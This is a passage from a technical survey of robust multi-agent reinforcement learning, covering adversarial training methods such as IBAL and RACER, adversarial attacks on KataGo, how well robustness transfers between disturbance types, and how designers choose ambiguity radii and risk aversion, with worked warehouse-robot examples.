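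A year later, three of the same researchers showed that WALL had a similar weakness. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacker that tries to stop agents from coordinating, regardless of the effect on their estimated return. The paper measures coordination by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If two robots toss a coin to choose an aisle and both take it, the mutual information between their choices is one bit, because one choice reveals the other. If they choose independently, it is zero.

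In each episode, the attacker randomly splits the team into two groups and hides the parts of each agent's observation that reveal most about the other group. With some probability, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with those least related to what the other group is doing. This probability can rise only once the team wins at least 80 per cent of its games.

The framework, IBAL, trains QMIX agents against this attacker. The win rates for the scenario with eight marines on each side were:

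| Training | No attack | Single-agent attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX without attacks | 92.8 | 70.8 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| ROMANCE | 98.1 | 90.0 | 33.3 | 11.0 |
| WALL | 96.5 | 93.7 | 85.5 | 13.5 |
| IBAL | 99.3 | 97.6 | 79.0 | 88.4 |

WALL won 85.5 per cent of games against the attack it had trained for and 13.5 per cent against the new one, hardly more than unprotected QMIX. IBAL kept most of its performance against Wolfpack, which it had not trained for, although WALL still did better against that attack.

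Lee, Kang and colleagues also tested the methods with one randomly chosen unit removed from the team. In a scenario with three units against three, IBAL won 93.5 per cent of games, ROMANCE 55.4 per cent and WALL 37.5 per cent. In a scenario with five against five, IBAL won 81.7 per cent and no other method won more than 8.3 per cent. These tests are more informative than the tests with IBAL's own attack, because no method was designed around a missing teammate. IBAL still has an advantage, because an agent that cannot see half its team already has to act as if those teammates were gone.

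IBAL mainly protects against lost coordination, and better coordination can't always make up for a weaker team. When three marines started with 20 per cent less health against three at full strength, IBAL won 1.7 per cent of games and the best other method won 6 per cent.

### An attacker that eases off

RACER, the method of Wu and colleagues, deals with attackers that are too strong to learn from. It trains a single simulated robot against one adversary, so it has not been shown to help teams. Its risk score R(s) measures how close the robot is to falling, for instance by how far its height is below a threshold. The adversary's reward is

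−(r + R(s)),

where r is the robot's reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while walking and 0 when it has fallen. An ordinary adversary gets −1 and 0 in these cases, so it tries to make the robot fall and keep it down. If a fallen robot has a risk score of 1.6 and a walking one has a score of 0, RACER's adversary gets −1 while the robot walks and −1.6 after a fall. It therefore does better by leaving the robot on its feet.

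"Risk-sensitive" has an unusual meaning here, because the risk score changes only the adversary's objective and the robot applies no risk measure to its own returns. The changed objective makes training more informative, but the adversary no longer looks for the worst case, so designers who most want to prevent falls still need to test for them separately.

RACER also penalises disagreement between its two critics' return estimates. The algorithm uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating returns, so if an attack drives the two estimates apart, the robot underestimates returns.

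For the final test, Wu and colleagues froze each trained robot and trained an adversary specifically to defeat it, which is a much harder test than replaying the adversary from training. RACER had the highest average return in all four tasks. In a running task, for example, it averaged 300, compared with 258 for RARL, the next best adversarially trained robot, but the standard deviation across five training runs was about 50 for both. In every task, RACER's lead over the next best adversarially trained robot was smaller than RACER's standard deviation, so the results are promising but do not establish an improvement.

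### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spots

In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers against finished agents in competitive games between simulated humanoid robots. They called the attackers adversarial policies. Some attackers won by falling over and moving in ways that made the other robot stumble, without ever touching it. The victim was more resistant when it couldn't see the attacker's position, which suggests that it had been reacting badly to what it saw.

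In 2022, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether stronger agents also have such weaknesses by attacking KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their first attacker exploited a technicality in how computers score the end of a game, and critics objected that this was not really a defeat at Go. A second attacker, playing by normal rules, won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to misjudge the safety of large groups of stones that form a ring.

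Amateurs could beat the attacker. Its method was simple enough for people to learn, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

A program can be strong on average and still have such weaknesses, because normal opponents rarely find them. If it misplays a type of position that comes up in one game in 10,000, fixing the error would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, but an attacker that can steer every game into that position may win nearly all of them. Self-play can also miss the error because both copies misjudge the position in the same way. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can beat a Nash strategy on average, so KataGo's losses show that self-play had not brought it close to an equilibrium.

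KataGo's developers added examples of the ring positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each finished program. The second defence was nine rounds of the adversarial training loop. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the network's design.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
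|---|---|
| Training on examples of the known weakness | 91% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the original attack, so a test with that attack alone would have made them look successful. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The programs had learned to handle the examples in their training without learning to evaluate such groups correctly in general. This happened even though Go should be an easier case than most, with exact rules, perfect observations and a program that is already superhuman. The published results for WALL and IBAL may also make them look more robust than they are, because they come from tests against a fixed list of attack types.

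## Why protection against one risk does not carry over to another

Each approach lets one thing vary and keeps the rest as it was in training.

| Approach | What is uncertain | What bounds it | Worst case: once or at each step | Solution | What training needs | Test that would show success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Markov game | transitions or rewards | a radius around the nominal model | at each step | robust Nash equilibrium or robust CCE | a simulator | changed physics, familiar partners |
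| Risk-averse team | luck, with known odds | the risk level | over the remaining return, recalculated at each step | joint policy with the best team CVaR | many simulated runs | average of the worst tenth of runs |
| Mean-field control with common noise | shocks to the whole population | a distance from the nominal shocks | at each step | the planner's best policy | a simulator of the shocks | the fleet's average under a shared shock |
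| Strategic risk aversion | the other players' choices | a penalty for leaving their current strategies | at each step | RQE | one adversary per agent | cross-play |
| Training with many partners | the partner's policy | the pool of partners | once, over the pool; many methods average instead | policy with the best worst-case or average return | a pool of partners | partners from a different procedure |
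| Training against attackers | actions, observations or messages | the type of attack and its budget | usually once, over the attacker's whole policy | policy that does best against its worst attacker | a trained attacker | a new attacker trained against the finished team |

A team of agents can pass a test against one disturbance without ever facing another. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that methods often target one type of uncertainty and that researchers test them in one-off environments. Their benchmark has more than 60 tasks and can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment. They found significant weaknesses in every method they tried.

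### Four robots and a handover

Suppose the warehouse robot has a third option, which is to hand its parcel to a partner at a meeting point. The handover brings 8 if the partner comes and −10 if it doesn't. In the nominal model, the partner fails to come with probability 0.05. If that probability is q, the handover is worth 8 − 18q. If the probability of a jam is p, the short aisle is still worth 10 − 30p.

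Four robots use the same nominal model but plan for different errors in it:

| The robot plans for | Handover | Short aisle | Long aisle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no errors | 7.1 | 7 | 4 | handover |
| jam probabilities up to 0.3 | 7.1 | 1 | 4 | handover |
| no-show probabilities up to 0.3 | 2.6 | 7 | 4 | short aisle |
| both | 2.6 | 1 | 4 | long aisle |

The second robot is safe from jams, but if the partner stays away on 30 per cent of trips, it gets 2.6 per trip, no more than the robot with no protection. A larger radius wouldn't help, because the robot would still choose the handover even if it allowed for a jam on every trip.

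The third robot can end up worse off than the unprotected one. If the partner is reliable but the jam probability rises to 0.3, the third robot gets 1 per trip and the unprotected robot gets 7.1, because caution about the partner led the third robot to choose the aisle. A robust agent learns to avoid options that its imagined adversary can spoil, but its training does not check whether the remaining options are fragile in some other way.

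### When protection does carry over

A risk measure applied to the final reward treats all causes of a low reward alike. With CVaR over the worst fifth of trips, the handover scores 3.5, the short aisle −5 and the long aisle 4, so the robot takes the long aisle, and no separate adversary is needed for each risk. This works only because both failures already have some probability in the nominal model.

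Protection can also carry over when one disturbance has the same effect as another. If a partner follows a fixed policy, averaging over its actions gives the robot an ordinary single-agent environment. An ambiguity set therefore protects against every possible fixed-policy partner if it covers the transition probabilities and rewards that each one produces.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a single agent that sees only part of the state and faces a finite list of possible environments, which may differ in their transitions, observations and rewards. Any such problem can be rewritten so that only the transitions and rewards differ, or only the observations and rewards, without changing which policies are best. For example, a faulty sensor becomes a changed transition if its reading is part of the state. The same algorithm can then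 handle either kind of error, but the list must still include the right alternatives. A list of environments that differ only in jam probability does not include one where a partner is missing.

Treating a partner as part of the environment fails when the partner responds to the agent's choices. Suppose the short aisle is closed for repairs, and the partner comes 95 per cent of the time if the robot went to the meeting point on its previous trip, and half the time otherwise. A robot that has been skipping the handover faces a no-show probability of 0.5, so it values the handover at −1 and keeps taking the long aisle, for a total of 40 over ten trips. If it went to the meeting point every time, it would average −1 on the first trip and 7.1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 62.9. Planning for the worst fixed no-show probability would only lower the robot's estimate of the handover's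 value, so it would still stay away.

Designers could include the partner's rule by adding the robot's previous choice to the state, but they would have to know that the partner reacts to that choice. A partner that is still learning has no fixed rule to include. The worst case also becomes too pessimistic, because an adversary that picks a new partner policy at every step can do things that no single partner would do.

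A smooth policy can protect against more than one risk. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), which introduced ERNIE, penalises policies whose actions change abruptly when observations change slightly. It uses this one penalty to address altered dynamics, noisy observations and changes in other agents' behaviour. All three can slightly change what an agent observes, and a smooth policy responds with slightly different actions. To handle a few malicious agents, however, the paper adds an extension that limits how much the team's estimated value can change when joint actions are altered.

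### Thirteen disturbances

The broadest evidence on carry-over comes from the October 2025 study by Li, Mao and colleagues. They used three common algorithms on 18 tasks and changed one training setting at a time, such as the learning rate, which gave 34 versions. Each version had five training runs. They then measured performance under 13 disturbances:

- Six affected observations: random noise, a simple worst-case attack and a learned attack, each applied weakly to all agents or strongly to one.
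- Six affected actions in the same way.
- One changed physical properties of the environment, such as mass, and counted the worst of 50 runs.

The correlation between performance under one disturbance and performance under another was significantly lower when the two affected different targets (observations, actions or the environment) than when they affected the same one. Disturbances to one agent and to all agents also differed, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

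Li and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generalise between these types, though their tests show only that the correlations are lower, not necessarily zero. The agents had no special training against disturbances and differed only in ordinary settings, so the main results show that a team that happens to withstand one disturbance may not withstand another. They do not directly show whether training against one disturbance protects against a different one.

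Differences between algorithms come closer to such a test. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO, two methods related to IPPO, coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training. Some experiments with robust methods fit the same pattern. M3DDPG, which prepares agents for altered actions, helped little against strong reward noise or false observations, and WALL failed against a new type of attack.

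General competence does carry over to some extent. Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated better were usually more robust, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Some settings, such as a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy, improved several measures. With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 53 per cent on average and robustness by 35 per cent. But Li and colleagues chose these settings using the same measures they report, so gains under new disturbances would probably be smaller. The settings also raised ERNIE's robustness by 66 per cent, although they had been chosen for ordinary methods.

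### Withstanding a shock and recovering from it

A team may also withstand a disturbance but fail to recover from it. Li and colleagues define robustness as the expected return while the disturbance is present. Resilience is the expected return after it has ended, starting from the state s_u in which disturbance u left the team:

resilience(π) = E[ r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + … ], with s(t) = s_u and no further disturbance.

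Suppose two fleets each normally earn 100 an hour, and a sensor fault lasts one hour. Fleet A earns 80 during the fault, but its robots end up in positions they never saw in training and earn only 40 an hour afterwards. Fleet B earns 20 during the fault and returns to 100 an hour as soon as it ends. Fleet A is more robust, and Fleet B is more resilient. One hour after the fault, both have earned 120, and from then on Fleet B is ahead.

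Robustness and resilience require different training. Fleet A needs to start more of its practice runs from unusual positions, while fleet B needs practice with faulty sensors. In the experiments, the two properties were strongly correlated under small disturbances but only weakly under large ones. A test that stops when the disturbance ends would miss fleet A's problem.

### New kitchens and new partners

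The clearest tests of transfer vary either the environment or the partner during training, then change the other at test time. Most use the cooking game Overcooked, where the kitchen layout is easy to change.

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) studied the two kinds of diversity separately in four games. In the first experiment, agents trained in self-play on between 1 and 10,000 levels, then played 100 new ones. Training on more levels improved performance on new levels in all four games, and with about 1,000 training levels, the gap in performance between training and new levels almost disappeared. However, training on more levels sometimes lowered performance on the training levels. In Capture the Flag, agents' skill ratings on a training level were 1,245 after training on 100 levels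 and 1,124 after training on 10,000.

In the second experiment, agents trained on one level in populations of different sizes. Agents in larger populations behaved in more varied ways, but this improved results in only two of the four games, Overcooked and Capture the Flag. In the other two games, agents did just as well after ordinary self-play. Because the agents trained on only one level, these results do not show whether varied partners prepare agents for new levels.

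Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested whether training with varied partners prepares agents for new kitchens. They compared agents trained on one kitchen with agents trained in self-play on a huge number of generated kitchens, a method they call cross-environment cooperation (CEC). The single-kitchen methods included fictitious co-play and E3T, which adds randomness to the partner's behaviour and trains the agent to predict it. On 100 new kitchens with new partners, fictitious co-play and E3T both scored 0, so training with varied partners had not prepared their agents for even slightly different kitchens.

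The reverse worked better. CEC agents had not trained on the five standard kitchens, yet they did better there with unfamiliar partners than agents that had. When 80 people played with the agents on two of the kitchens, CEC scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. People still rated CEC as less frustrating and more adaptable, and collided with it least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned general habits, such as getting out of the way. Further training on a single kitchen improved results there but made the agents worse on new ones.

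The generator made the test kitchens by rearranging the equipment within the wall layouts of the five standard kitchens, so they were more familiar than they sound. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) retrained CEC agents and tested them on 32 other kitchens, many of them rotated, mirrored or narrowed versions of one another. The average return was 0.46, or about one soup in 43 games, since a delivered soup earns 20.

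Their own benchmark tests agents with both new kitchens and new partners. The best method used one network to design training kitchens for the other networks. Even with familiar partners, its agents delivered at least two soups in only 14.6 per cent of games on the standard kitchens. Their average return was 13, compared with 217 for agents trained on those kitchens. With unfamiliar partners, they often did only slightly better than an agent acting at random. Poor training material explains part of the failure, since about a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to solve.

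Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that training in varied environments alone was not enough in a game where two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. The researchers tested agents with new goal positions, new partners, or both. Agents trained with ordinary self-play or fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Agents trained with CEC, which varies the environment, handled new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both changed, they scored about half as much as agents trained with CECP, the paper's own method.

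One explanation is that varying the environment removes only the conventions that fail in some of the environments. Suppose two robots have to meet at one of two loading bays, whose positions change every day. "Go to the northern bay" works every day, and so does "go to the southern bay". A self-play team can learn either rule, and rearranging the bays will not reveal that the choice was arbitrary. Robots from teams with opposite rules never meet. But a rule such as "always walk clockwise around the counter" may fail once the counter moves, so training in varied kitchens would discourage it.

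CECP, or cross-environment co-play, trains several self-play agents on many environments and saves copies at different stages of training. A new agent then trains with these copies, also on many environments, and learns to predict the next state. To predict well, it has to anticipate its partner's actions. Removing the prediction task lowered performance. Jha and colleagues had already tried combining varied partners and environments without much success, so training with both may not be enough by itself.

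In a study with 73 people on two standard kitchens that CECP had not seen in training, CECP scored significantly higher than five other methods, including CEC and fictitious co-play. Testing with people matters because the artificial partners in the goal game may give CECP an advantage, since it trained with very similar agents. CECP did better than fictitious co-play and CoMeDi even though its partners' behaviour varied less on the standard kitchens. It varied slightly less than in fictitious co-play and much less than in CoMeDi, which is designed for variety.

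Changing the environment can also produce varied partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create virtual versions of a task with some states blocked. Agents then encounter many imperfect partner policies without anyone redesigning the environment. The method improved coordination with new partners, including people.

### Choosing environments and partners together

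Even a designer who varies both can miss the combinations that matter. Suppose a robot's regret, the reward it loses by not playing as well as possible, depends on the aisle and the partner as follows:

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide aisle | 6 | 6 |
| Narrow aisle | 1 | 9 |

On average, the wide aisle is harder than the narrow one, and partner 2 is harder than partner 1. A designer who picks the harder aisle and the harder partner separately gets the wide aisle with partner 2, which has a regret of 6, and misses the pair with a regret of 9. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports such cases in a laser-tag game and a racing game. Its method, MAESTRO, keeps a separate list of difficult environments for each opponent and trains the agent on the pairs with the highest regret.

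MAESTRO is designed for two-player zero-sum games, and regret may not be the best way to choose training cases in cooperative games. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) generated 6,000 Overcooked kitchens and found that choosing training cases by the agent's return worked better than choosing them by regret, though it used only three random seeds. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) also extends its method for selecting partners to selecting pairs of partners and environments. Its agents scored higher than earlier ones in a study with people.

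### Choosing a radius

Once designers know what may vary, they still have to choose the radius, which sets how much variation to protect against. If it is too small, the agent isn't protected, and if it is too large, the agent gives up reward unnecessarily.

One approach sets the radius from the amount of data, so that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with high probability. If 2 of 20 test trips jammed, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the jam probability is about 0.28. The short aisle is worth only about 1.5 in the worst case, so the robot takes the long one. If 20 of 200 trips jammed, the limit falls to about 0.14 and the short aisle is worth at least 5.7. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) also describes a less demanding rule, under which the set only has to contain a distribution that would lead to the same learned solution as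 the true distribution.

These limits cover only errors from having too little data. Ten million simulated trips would shrink the radius to almost nothing, even if the simulator's floor had the wrong friction, so designers need some data from outside the simulator. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) proposes training one solution for each of several radii, collecting a few samples from the place of use, and keeping the solution that does best on them. The paper deals with predictions that change people's behaviour. A partner's behaviour can also change with the policy, so data collected under one policy may not show how the partner will react to another.

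Cross-validation does something similar with existing data. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (2020) repeatedly holds out part of the data, solves the problem on the rest for each candidate radius, and picks the radius with the lowest average cost on the held-out part. This can improve average performance, but it is a weak test of safety because a radius near zero will usually look best if the data contain no bad periods.

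*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead checks the guarantee against validation data. For each radius, the robust calculation gives a worst-case result, and the method counts how many batches of validation data do at least that well. It then picks a radius at which at least 90 per cent of the batches meet this standard. The candidate radii do not have to shrink as the data grow, so the method can allow for a model that stays wrong even with more data.

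The required radius depends on the batch size, even if the true jam probability is exactly the nominal 0.1. In batches of 20 trips through the short aisle, chance alone often produces three or four jams, so the radius has to be 0.1 for the guarantee to hold 90 per cent of the time. In batches of 100 trips, a radius of 0.04 is enough. With small batches, the radius partly covers ordinary bad luck, so designers who want it to cover only errors in the model need large batches.

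*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a network to predict a high quantile of its own forecast error, so the radius of the ambiguity set grows when forecasts are unreliable. Separate parts of the training objective keep the radius from becoming needlessly large and from shrinking to zero.

Most of this work concerns single decisions or forecasts. In long tasks, small changes at each step can add up, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) left open how to choose the radius. The most direct check in a simulator is to run the trained agents under disturbances of several sizes, including some larger than the radius.

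None of these rules will show a designer that they have left out a kind of uncertainty. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) treats choosing what may vary as a separate step before setting the radius. In the handover example, a designer could set the radius for jams correctly, and the robot could still wait for a partner who never comes.

### Choosing a degree of risk aversion

The risk aversion parameter τ is harder to interpret than a radius, but designers can interpret it through the imaginary adversary. With entropic risk, the adversary multiplies the odds of a no-show by exp(18τ), because a no-show costs the robot 18 compared with a successful handover. Setting τ ≈ 0.12 raises the no-show probability from 5 to 30 per cent, so a designer who thinks 30 per cent is a plausible limit can start with that value of τ.

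The same τ would raise the jam probability from 10 to about 79 per cent, because a jam lowers the return by 30 and was more likely to begin with. Using one τ for both risks therefore does not make agents equally cautious about both. Agents that face uncertain partners and an uncertain environment may need a separate τ for each, and the experiments should vary these values one at a time.

Increasing risk aversion can also help up to a point and then hurt, as it did for the two robots pushing an object. A designer should therefore try several levels of risk aversion with partners that were not used in training, and then use a new set of partners for the final test. Otherwise the chosen level may suit only the partners used to select it.

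### What hedging against everything costs

The robot that guards against both jams and no-shows always takes the long aisle. If the nominal model is right, it earns 3.1 less per trip than it would with the handover. If the probabilities of a jam and a no-show both rise to 0.3, the long aisle earns 4 and the handover 2.6, so the robot gains 1.4. The long aisle therefore earns more on average only if the chance that the partner has become unreliable is above 69 per cent.

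The performance lost by planning for the worst case also depends on whether everything can go wrong at once. If ten independent quantities each have a one-in-ten chance of being at their worst, all ten are at their worst together only one time in ten billion. Choosing the worst value of each quantity separately means planning for that combination.

Suppose the designers know that either jams or no-shows may rise to 0.3, but never both. The robot can then choose the handover with probability 0.57 and the short aisle otherwise. If jams increase, it averages 0.57 × 7.1 + 0.43 × 1, or about 4.5, and it averages about the same if no-shows increase. This guarantee is better than the long aisle's 4, and the robot averages about 7.1 when neither increases.

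When the robot can observe and survive failures, it may do better to watch for changes than to guard against all of them in advance. Suppose it uses the handover for 20 trips and switches to the short aisle if the partner fails to come at least four times. With a reliable partner, it would switch by mistake less than 2 per cent of the time. If the no-show probability had risen to 0.3, it would switch 89 per cent of the time, and it would lose about 88 over those 20 trips compared with taking the short aisle. Always taking the long aisle would lose 3,100 over 1,000 trips with a reliable partner. But if a single missed handover could destroy the robot, it might not survive long enough to detect the change.
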